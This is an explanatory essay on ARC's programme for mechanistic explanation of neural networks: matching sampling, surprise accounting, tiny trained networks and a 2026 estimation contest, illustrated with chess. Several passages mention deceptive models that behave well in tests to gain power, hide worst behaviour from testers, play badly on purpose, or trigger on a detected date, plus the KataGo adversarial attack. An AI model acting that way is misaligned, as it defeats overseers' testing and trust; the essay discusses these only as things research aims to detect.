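Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, makes the same distinction in *Returning to ARC* (2026), between "learning about the environment" and "testing computational machinery". He describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. When a simulation gives a surprising result, such as billiard balls gathering on one side of a table, people have nearly always come to understand it. He gives less than even odds to the second bet, that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it.

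The history of mathematics supports the first bet, though people probably remember solved puzzles better than unsolved ones. Matolcsi mentions a possible exception, the Hadamard conjecture. It states that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but researchers at ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it while Matolcsi was there. Similarly, the rules and the programs determine the queen's value, but there may be no explanation of it much shorter than the games themselves.

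The new position is at least easier to prove wrong. In 2025, researchers who failed to explain a chess program could have blamed a brute regularity. The 2026 reply acknowledges that they can no longer do so.

### AlphaZero and networks trained on human games

AlphaZero is the clearest case of a purely computational system. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes it as a powerful network with "no training set". In principle, a short program containing the rules and the learning method, together with a random seed, determines every weight. The queen's value of 9.5 that Tomašev and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero's games is therefore a fact about the computation, and by ARC's current standard, somebody should be able to explain it.

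The short program isn't a satisfying explanation by itself. The only obvious way to get the queen's value from it is to run it, which means repeating AlphaZero's training and then playing the games. Winer suggests the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. For chess, the longer programs might include facts that the short one only implies, such as the fact that a king and queen can force checkmate against a lone king. This is speculation, and Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

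The rules of chess don't determine how often a club player overlooks a fork, so anyone who wants to explain the results of human games has to learn this from data. But much about a network trained on those games is still computational. Maia-3, which predicts human moves, has fixed weights, so its output in any position is a computational fact. Pav's value of 9.6 for the queen also follows by calculation from the recorded games. The calculation can't show why next month's games should give a similar value, because that depends on how people will play.

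An explanation of Pav's figure could take the queen's value of 9.6 as given, along with a separate number for each of the other pieces. A deductive-statistical explanation, in Hempel's sense, could take as given only the rules and a description of how people choose their moves, and derive the piece values from those. It could also predict how the queen's value would change if pawns could move sideways, provided people chose their moves in a similar way under the new rules.

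A network can have a training set and still be computational in ARC's sense. Stockfish's network learned from stored positions, but Leela, which learned by playing itself, scored those positions. If the positions also came from games between engines, then known programs produced all the data, and Stockfish's evaluation is as much a computational fact as AlphaZero's.

Matolcsi also raises the case of a model that uses outside tools. If a model solves problems using web search, an explanation of its success has to involve what is on the web. ARC answered at the time that the explanation should contain as much information about such things as the model has. Matolcsi couldn't see how this would explain the model's actual success rather than its beliefs about its success. The 2026 reply makes clear that ARC wants to explain actual success. The explanation may include facts about the environment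 that ARC would learn from data, such as the fact that a calculator gives correct answers.

Explanations that refer to goals are harder to classify. Matolcsi gives the example of food in a shop, which most people would explain by saying that the staff are competent and that their job is to stock the shelves. "White won because Stockfish was playing White" is a similar explanation. It is often good enough, but it would fit equally well if Stockfish had won because of a bug in the opponent's program. Matolcsi never found out how much of this kind of reasoning ARC would allow.

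### A function chosen at random

Some facts have no deeper explanation. The 2026 reply gives the example of a function chosen at random. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of 1,024 inputs and records the results. A network can learn the table only by storing it, and there is no further reason why input 517 goes with heads.

There are $2^{1024}$ possible tables but fewer than $2^{1014}$ descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than 10 bits compared with listing all the results. Chess results are more regular than most such tables. Six weights fitted to some games help to predict others, which couldn't happen if every result were a separate coin toss.

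However, a table that looks random may have a short explanation. If a known program generated the "coin tosses" from a known seed, the program and the seed determine every entry. Whether a table is a brute fact therefore depends on where it came from, and an analyst who sees only the entries might never discover that.

Winer has a similar concern about finished networks. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were like that, analysing them after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it appears during training. So ARC has a practical reason to study a network's history, as Saphra recommends, even if it only wants to understand how the finished network works.

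### How much to explain

Matolcsi thought the hardest problem was deciding how much effort to spend on each fact. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory that connects them. An explanation of its correct answers has to include both. Most people would prefer an explanation that derived them from gravity. But a program that searched for such connections might spend its time rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned. This could take far more compute than training the model did, and the search might run out of time before it reached anything related to deception.

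In 2025, ARC planned to limit the search to some percentage of the computing power used for training. A scoring rule would measure how important it was to explain each part of the model's behaviour, so that the search would start with the parts that were important and easy to explain. Matolcsi calls this capacity allocation. To work, the scoring rule would have to treat "Obama" following "Barack" like an axiom, which needs no further explanation. It would also have to reward the search for breaking "the model behaves well in tests" into parts, such as "the model wants power" and "behaving well in tests helps it to get power", if that was how the model reasoned.

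Matolcsi knew of no scoring rule that would do both. Such a rule would probably have to reward explanations only for what the model understands, and Matolcsi suspected that this might not make sense. One of ARC's main test cases was a small network that finds the second-largest number in a list, and it is hard to say what such a network understands.

ARC had also considered working backwards from catastrophic actions. Researchers would attach a slow but reliable checker that detects such actions, then explain only why it so rarely finds one. For a chess program, this would be like explaining only why it seldom allows checkmate in one move. That would be a smaller task, but Matolcsi says ARC had no actual plan for tracing the checker's output back to the relevant parts of the model.

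*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an earlier Alignment Research Center (ARC) post by Christiano, argues that finding an explanation might take a manageable amount of computation. It proposes searching for the explanation while training the model. If the explanation is no larger than the model, a random search should find it as quickly as it finds the model. But explanations can be larger than what they explain. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, while some correlations might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano answers that a pattern can cause a large correlation only if it often arises by chance, so a search that uses no more computation than running the grid should find it too.

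This argument works best for patterns that recur. Gravity is a harder case, because people knew that apples fall and the Moon goes round the Earth long before anyone connected the two.

In the discussion under Matolcsi's essay, one participant argued that ordinary training already solves the allocation problem. Nobody tells a model which facts to memorise and which to derive from something more general, yet it learns a useful mixture. An explanation trained similarly would take "Obama" as given only to the extent that the model does. A sceptic replied that training only has to improve the model's performance, whereas an explanation also has to reveal scheming, even if the scheming doesn't improve performance. The sceptic seems right that ordinary training gives no reason to expect an explanation to do this.

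### Simpler facts

By 2026, ARC thought it could do without capacity allocation when explaining the model itself. It now imagines a family of estimators,

$$G_m(X \mid \pi)$$

where $X$ is the quantity to predict, $\pi$ is the explanation and $m$ is the amount of computation allowed. ARC would build up $\pi$ over the course of training, and for a network with a trillion parameters it would have roughly a trillion parameters too. It would describe the structure of the whole network, so nobody would have to choose in advance which behaviours to explain. Details with no structure behind them wouldn't go into $\pi$ at all. The estimator would deal with those by computing for longer.

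An estimator may need a little extra advice to answer a very specific question. If someone asks about the one position in a million where a chess program does worst, the estimator may need about 20 extra bits to get the answer right, because $2^{20}$ is about a million and so it takes about 20 bits to pick out that position.

ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to take as given, and it prefers simpler ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, which a model stores in a tiny share of its parameters. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model, even though it is short in English, because it refers to everything the model might do. It could be a fact about the data if someone had drawn inputs at random and thrown out every one on which this model misbehaved, but no reasonable learning method would guess that the data was produced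 that way.

This is a good answer to the worry that "the model behaves well" might pass as a bare fact as easily as "Obama" does, but it doesn't settle how much of a simpler regularity to explain. Storing a handful of numbers would be much simpler than describing how people choose their moves if an explanation had to account only for Pav's piece values. But one description of how people play could replace thousands of separate averages in an explanation of millions of human games. So the 9.6 could be a bare fact in one explanation and a derived result in another, depending on what else each must cover.

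A preference for simplicity doesn't remove the problem with gravity either, and may make it worse. One law can be simpler than a long list of facts about falling and orbiting objects, so the preference would push the search towards the computationally demanding discovery that Matolcsi feared. ARC plans to limit this by learning roughly the same facts as the model, by similar methods, until they are enough to predict how well the model performs. For a model that has learned only about apples and the Moon, the two separate facts would be enough. According to the 2026 reply, ARC has given this part of the plan less attention.

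In a purely computational system, ARC can't rely only on the facts the model represents. AlphaZero's network might encode that an extra queen usually wins without representing any of the reasons. ARC would still want to derive the queen's value from the rules and the programs, which might require rediscovering parts of chess theory. ARC hopes that this would take no more computation than playing the games, but it hasn't shown this for chess.

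### Trusting samples of nature but not of a model

ARC's methods are supposed to be mechanistic, which for Winer means never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A chess program that won 100 test games might still lose most of the others, so a mechanistic estimate of its win rate has to come from how the program works. But no analysis of a chatbot can reveal how often people ask for help with homework or advice about relationships. Someone has to count those requests in a sample and assume that other people's questions will be similar.

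Winer allows this because nothing has adjusted the parameters of nature to look good to people. Training has heavily adjusted the model's parameters so that its behaviour does look good to them, and it may have produced a model that fools them. ARC would therefore learn about the inputs from samples, but would take the model apart to find out what it does with them.

Suppose a program answers correctly whenever a measurement $x$ is above zero. The measurements follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The mean is actually 0, so the program is right half the time. A researcher wants to estimate that accuracy from 100 measurements. Running the program on all 100 and counting the correct answers gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. Using the measurements to estimate the mean, then calculating how much of the curve lies above zero, gives a standard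 error of about 4 points. Counting would need about 157 measurements to do as well.

The gain comes from knowing the shape of the curve. If the measurements were actually lopsided, with a mean of 0 but 60% of them below zero, the calculation would still give about 50% when the true figure was 40%. Collecting more measurements wouldn't correct the error, but counting correct answers would eventually give the right figure.

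Winer mentions data poisoning, where someone plants misleading examples in the data, as one exception to trusting nature, but the problem is wider. The programs that beat KataGo left its training data alone and steered their games towards rings of stones, which samples from ordinary games would rarely have contained. People also write much of what is online to persuade or to sell something. A model's inputs often come from people or programs with their own aims, so it can be a mistake to treat them as part of an indifferent nature.

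The case against sampling a model is also easy to overstate. Once training is over, a network's average result over a random sample of new games is an unbiased estimate of its average over all such games, even if the network is deceptive. But sampling can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something terrible on one input in 10 million, a million random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. A million samples of people's questions will miss a one-in-10-million question just as often, so Winer's distinction must rest on what the unseen cases are likely to contain. Training tends to remove the failures that show up and leave the ones that don't, as happened with KataGo's rings, and a deceptive model might show its worst behaviour only in situations that testers never create.

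Describing the data may also require another neural network. A bell curve needs only a mean and a standard deviation, but people's questions and chess games are far more complicated, and one of Winer's examples is a model that generates realistic inputs. That model's parameters also come from training, so Winer's reason for trusting nature doesn't apply to it. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay objected that this only moves the problem to the network that generates the inputs. Another replied that if explaining a network during training adds little work, researchers could explain the generator too. That may be true, but it assumes that ARC has already learned to explain networks trained on real data.

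In chess, Maia-3 could stand in for human players. The queen's value in games between copies of Maia-3 is a fact about the computation, and an analyst could in principle derive it without looking at any more human games. To find out whether people would get similar results with an extra queen, the analyst would still have to compare Maia-3's play with human play.

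## Predicting an average without playing the games

ARC wants to explain every fact about a known computation, so it needs a test for whether an explanation is good enough. An average counts as explained when someone can deduce it from the computation's structure at least as accurately as they could estimate it by sampling random cases with the same amount of computing. Nobody has passed this test for a chess program, but a much simpler game shows what passing it involves.

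### A game with ten chips

Two players have ten chips between them and bet one chip at a time on a fair coin until one of them has all ten. A player who starts with three chips wins with probability 0.30. On each bet, the player is as likely to gain a chip as to lose one, so the expected number of chips at the end is still three. The player ends with either ten chips or none, so if $p$ is the probability of winning, $10p = 3$.

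Someone who didn't notice this could play the game 10,000 times and count the wins. The fraction of wins would be close to 0.30, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7 / 10{,}000} \approx 0.0046$. A game lasts 21 bets on average, so this takes about 210,000 coin tosses, and halving the error would take four times as many tosses.

The deduction also covers games that nobody has played. The answer is still 0.30 if the players vary their stakes, as long as neither bets more than the other can match. But the deduction assumes a fair coin. If the coin favours the opponent by 51 to 49, the player's expected holdings fall with every bet, and the chance of winning is about 0.26. The record of 10,000 games gives no reason to expect either result.

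### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that something similar is possible for any program, including a neural network. Let $M_\theta$ be a program with parameters $\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into a number. In chess, $x$ could be the random numbers that two engines use to vary their moves, and the output could be 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. An estimator $G$ is an algorithm that takes the parameters and an explanation $\pi$ and estimates the program's average output.

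As Neyman and colleagues first state it, the principle says that every set of parameters has an explanation that isn't much longer than the parameters themselves. With that explanation, the estimator meets two limits for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{time} \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right), \qquad \big(G - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

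Both limits match what sampling can achieve. Running $1/\varepsilon^2$ random cases takes about the allowed time, with the $O$ covering a constant factor, and gives the allowed squared error on average. In the chip game, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ corresponds to 10,000 games. The variance of a single result is 0.21, so the limit on the squared error is 0.21/10,000 = 0.000021, or about 0.0046 squared.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, which rules out sampling itself. ARC has no formal definition of this word, but Neyman and colleagues give an example. Suppose a program takes $n$ bits as input, and the only explanation so far suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average would now be 1. The mechanistic estimate is

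$$\frac{100}{2^n}$$

because the estimator has learned about 100 of the $2^n$ inputs and has no reason to think the others are similar. With 20 bits, that is about 0.0001. If the program really does output 1 every time, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator may output 1 only after reading it. Sampling shows that there is probably some reason for the result, without showing what it is.

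This caution can make an estimate more accurate. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives the example of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, scoring +1 for a number with an even count of prime factors and −1 for one with an odd count. The average of 1,000 randomly chosen scores would typically differ from the true average by about 0.03. A mechanistic estimator that assumes the scores behave like coin tosses starts from zero, and checking 1,000 numbers moves its estimate by at most a millionth. If the assumption is right, the true average is typically only about 0.00003 from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times more accurate than the sampled one. Otherwise, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate until someone explains the pattern in the scores.

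### Why writing down the answer doesn't count

The principle as stated so far has a loophole. The explanation could just be "the average is 0.30", which is short and lets the estimator answer perfectly at once. Similarly, "a queen is worth nine pawns" would pass as an explanation of the queen's value.

Neyman and colleagues close the loophole by adding a random question $c$, chosen after the explanation is fixed. The estimator must now predict $\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]$ and, on average over the questions, do at least as well as sampling. For chess, $c$ could be the starting position. The explanation for a network with 191 million parameters can be roughly that long, which is far too short to list the winning chances from a trillion positions.

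The ten-chip game is too small for this to matter, because a player can start with only nine different amounts, and a list of nine answers is short. With a billion chips the list would be too long, but the rule "divide your chips by the total" would stay the same length.

### Why an explanation should exist

It isn't obvious that a method with such a strict rule about unseen cases could match sampling. ARC is optimistic because of the no-coincidence principle, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a formal conjecture about computation. It mentions prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, which are in a sense more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians can explain this informally, but their only proof assumes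 strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

What counts as a coincidence in a network depends on what a network with random weights would do. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) study random networks as that baseline in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*.

Neyman and colleagues describe a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple analysis predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible reason is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, so their outputs are correlated. An explanation could include this fact. Another possible reason is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is then no further reason for the 49%, so the explanation would include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and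 the estimator would check the 1,024 combinations itself.

If the estimator has time to check only 512 of them, it counts the rest as half ones and half zeros. When the outcomes are like coin tosses, its typical error is 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples. The advantage is small because most of what remains is random. This is why ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in every case, although it expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

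The principle therefore allows brute facts, but only after the explanation has described any structure there is. The queen's value could depend partly on thousands of accidents about which tactics happen to work. An estimator would have to work through those accidents, and an explanation that gave only the average would leave out everything else.

### Charging an explanation for its length

ARC has a second measure of an explanation, called surprise accounting, which also penalises explanations that have too many adjustable parts. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*,

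$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Both parts are measured in bits. An explanation adds one bit for each yes-or-no fact it contains that was equally likely to be true or false. Whatever remains unlikely after the explanation adds more bits.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The table shows how this total changes as someone notices more of the structure.

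| What the explanation has pointed out | Cost of the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three-quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row is a complete explanation. The bottom half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. Noticing the NOT gates hardly reduces the total at first, because they add 15 bits and remove about 15. They become useful only together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs.

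Surprise accounting gives a reason to distrust some of the formulas for deriving piece values from the rules. Muller and others adjusted constants until a formula matched the traditional values. Suppose a formula has three constants, each chosen from 32 possible settings, so specifying them takes 15 bits. If the formula then matches three piece values, each with a precision of one in 32, it reduces the surprise by the same 15 bits, so it has explained nothing, even if it looks reasonable.

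It also suggests when a list of averages is enough. For ARC, a lookup table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. This improves on the argument that the statistic is enough, because the conclusion depends on which other explanations are available. For ordinary chess alone, four piece values add so little to the total that a derivation from the rules might add more than it saved. But Tomašev and colleagues fitted piece values for ten sets of rules, 40 numbers in all. One method that predicted all 40 from the rules would probably have a lower total than the table.

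ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection used to choose its weights. It regards this goal as harder than matching sampling, which is now its main focus.

### The queen as a test

As a test in chess, ARC proposes predicting how much losing the queen lowers a program's chance of beating a particular opponent. Suppose the program normally wins half its games and losing the queen reduces its chance of winning by 96.2%, as in ARC's illustration. Playing 10,000 games with the queen and 10,000 without it would measure the reduction with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If the programs play without search and each game lasts 40 moves per side, these games take 1.6 million network runs. To pass, a mechanistic estimate would have to be at least as accurate using no more computing than that. It would also have to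 do well from other starting positions, and when allowed more or less computing.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, acknowledge that the matching sampling conjecture is bold because it implies that someone could predict an average over games without playing them, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies. The conjecture applies only if the estimator also has a record of how training selected the weights. (Wilson Wu of this paper isn't the David Wu who wrote KataGo.)

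In chess, the expected result of the game is like the expected number of chips. Averaged over the moves the programs might make, it is the same before and after each move. But nobody can read it from the board the way a gambler counts chips, so the best available guess is the output of a value head.

A value head is an awkward case for ARC's standard. It easily meets the limits on time and length, because it needs only a single run of the network, is no longer than the network, and works for any starting position. It fails the limit on error if the tolerance is small, because running it again doesn't reduce its error, but it might meet the limit if the tolerance is large enough. The only objection then is that it isn't mechanistic, since it learned from a sample of games and is reliable only if new positions resemble them. Whether this rules it out depends on what "mechanistic" means, which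 ARC hasn't defined.

According to a reply on ARC's behalf in the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, an explanation of a chess program should also help to find positions where the program fails, by identifying what its play relies on and then looking for positions where that doesn't hold. For KataGo, this would mean finding the ring attack by analysing the network instead of training an attacker. If a program had learned to play badly on purpose in certain situations, the estimate of its winning chances should fall in those situations, even if nobody had seen it do so.

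According to the same reply, an explanation of a chess network should be as hard to find as one of a language model, apart from the problem of unknown inputs. The prediction also requires an explanation of both players. For a handwritten program, people would have to write part of the explanation themselves. ARC conjectures that this would not be much harder than designing the program.

### What works for random networks

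ARC started with networks that have random weights, because training hasn't given them any structure and the explanation can be empty. Wu and colleagues estimate such a network's average output when its inputs follow a bell curve.

The method tracks how the distribution of the numbers inside the network changes from one layer to the next. A typical unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. Estimating this average from 10,000 random inputs would give a standard error of about 0.006. Each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of hundreds of these outputs. This sum also nearly follows a bell curve, so the method can repeat the calculation with a new mean and standard deviation.

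The method also tracks cumulants, because the distribution isn't exactly a bell curve and the units don't vary independently. The first two orders are the means and the covariances, and higher orders measure how the distribution differs from a bell curve. If the network has $n$ units in each layer and the method tracks cumulants up to order $K$, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the network gets wider.

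For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, while sampling needs $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$. The proof covers a restricted type of unit and applies when the required error is small enough. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the method was around 1,000 times better than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better for networks with four. With eight, the most detailed version was worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code spends most of its running time on steps that account for few of those operations, so the method is still slower in practice than expected from the counts.

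The method does especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take. When the probability is below 1 in 5,695, sampling is worse than guessing zero. The method's error was still below 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000.

Knowing the structure can help even more with rare events. Neyman and colleagues imagine a disaster that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the disaster by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ cases, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition separately, with about three million cases in total, and multiply the results. This matters for safety because a rare failure can become common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025)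 gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

Averages are much harder to estimate for trained networks. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this worked slightly less well than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates get worse as training gives the weights structure. By 2025, ARC had also made partial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the weights after that layer.

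ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, for testing explanations. ARC has most studied the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list of random numbers.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
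| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Incomplete |

The 10-parameter network only has to find the smaller of two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. It chooses according to the sign of $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the network is always right. In the other two, it would always be right if $a_0$ and $a_1$ were equal, but they differ by about one part in $2^{11}$. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost identical. The error rate, calculated from the geometry, is about 1 in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or 1 in 13,000. Measuring this rate would take tens of thousands of samples.

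Under surprise accounting, this explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, mostly because $a_0$ and $a_1$ are so nearly equal. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that many bits to select the network, so it considers the explanation complete. The analysis also showed how to write down weights that never make a mistake.

Checking regions one by one doesn't work for the 432-parameter network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC instead looked for recognisable features, as Lin and colleagues did with Leela. ARC could describe what five of the network's 16 hidden units compute. One tracks the largest number so far, for example, and another finds the largest number with one recent entry left out, then subtracts the latest entry. This suggested a handmade network with 22 hidden units that is right 99% of the time.

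Most researchers would call that good progress in understanding the network. ARC calls the explanation incomplete because it doesn't predict the 95.3%. The description of the five units is approximate, the other 11 are mostly tangled together, and the handmade network works partly by a different method. ARC would consider an estimate that matched sampling for this network a major breakthrough.

A commenter under *Returning to ARC* claims to have calculated the network's accuracy from its weights, and the result matches a sampled figure of 0.953019 to the last digit. Even with a million samples, the sampled figure would typically differ from the true accuracy by about 0.0002. The exact match therefore suggests that both figures came from the same inputs. If so, the calculation sorted errors the network had already made rather than predicting them.

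Leela's 2024 network has about 250,000 times as many parameters as this one. Playing a game of chess also means running the same network repeatedly on a changing board. Neyman and colleagues expect networks that reuse their weights in this way to be much harder to analyse, even when the weights are random, because complicated structure can arise more easily. So the queen test is several steps beyond anything ARC has done.

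### The 2026 contest

In 2026 ARC and the competition website AIcrowd started a public contest to improve on the method for random networks. Contestants receive the weights of a random network and must estimate its average output as accurately as possible within a fixed amount of computing. The warm-up round used networks with 256 units per layer and eight hidden layers, which is roughly where ARC's method starts to do worse than sampling.

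AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced the first prize round, which is harder. According to jamesrahenry, who wrote about the contest, the networks now have 32 layers, and the prizes total more than $150,000 over two phases, including $50,000 for this phase.

Contestants may use sampling, and ARC encourages them to use language models. ARC expects the best entries to avoid sampling entirely, so the results could be evidence for or against ARC's view. If a clever form of sampling won at 32 layers, that would suggest mechanistic methods work only for shallow networks. A mechanistic winner would be encouraging, but it would be little evidence about trained networks, which AIcrowd calls the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

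By late September 2026, ARC doesn't seem to have published an estimate that matches sampling for the 432-parameter network or for any game-playing network.

### Whether anyone could find the explanation

The first form of the matching sampling principle is only a claim that an explanation exists, and an explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it. Neyman and colleagues therefore propose a stronger version, in which a second algorithm monitors the training and builds the explanation as it goes, taking about as long as the training. For AlphaZero, this would roughly double the computation needed for training.

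There is little evidence yet that this is possible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in an older post that its plan is most likely to fail at finding the explanations, because there is no simple argument that this should be feasible. Christiano puts the chance that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it at below 50%, and ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. Those goals cover networks trained on real-world data, and ARC would have to achieve them before AI makes its work obsolete. His odds for chess alone might be higher. He also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually soon for such an ambitious research programme.

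ARC's plan to track training may avoid the problem of scrambled weights for new networks, but not for existing ones whose training nobody recorded in enough detail. The estimator would also have to rely on parts of the explanation that it couldn't verify. Suppose a training program tries a million sets of weights and keeps the set with the luckiest average. An algorithm that tracked this process could show that the weights were unusually lucky, but the weights alone wouldn't confirm it.

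### An explanation that nobody can read

Even a successful explanation might not help a person understand anything. Neyman and colleagues say that it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a compressed description explains something only if it helps someone understand, so by their standard an incomprehensible description might not be an explanation at all.

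This problem doesn't show up in the chip game, because the argument that gives 0.30 is also easy to follow. In chess, a grandmaster's account of double attacks and king hunts helps a reader see why a queen is strong, but it can't predict a 96.2% reduction. A file with hundreds of millions of numbers might predict that reduction exactly without helping the reader understand it.

Such a file could still be useful for understanding the queen. If the estimator accepted rule changes as input, a person could ask how much the queen would be worth with sideways-moving pawns, on a wider board, or without the ability to move diagonally. Tomašev and colleagues had to train a new network for each set of rules, which limited them to ten. With thousands of accurate answers that each took little computation, people might find a pattern simple enough to state, much as the shortcut for counting knight moves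 shows how the count depends on the board. They would have to find that pattern themselves, since ARC's standard doesn't require one.

The standard is also useful for rejecting explanations that only sound good. An exact endgame table can't pass in general, because building it takes the same enormous effort even when a rough answer would do. A story about why queens are strong fails because it doesn't give a number, and the fitted nine fails because it answers only the question it was fitted to. When ARC required a number for a small network, five well-described units weren't enough. An explanation that fails the test can still have value. The reasons people give for the queen's strength may be correct but incomplete, and an estimator that passed would presumably have to take them into account in some form.
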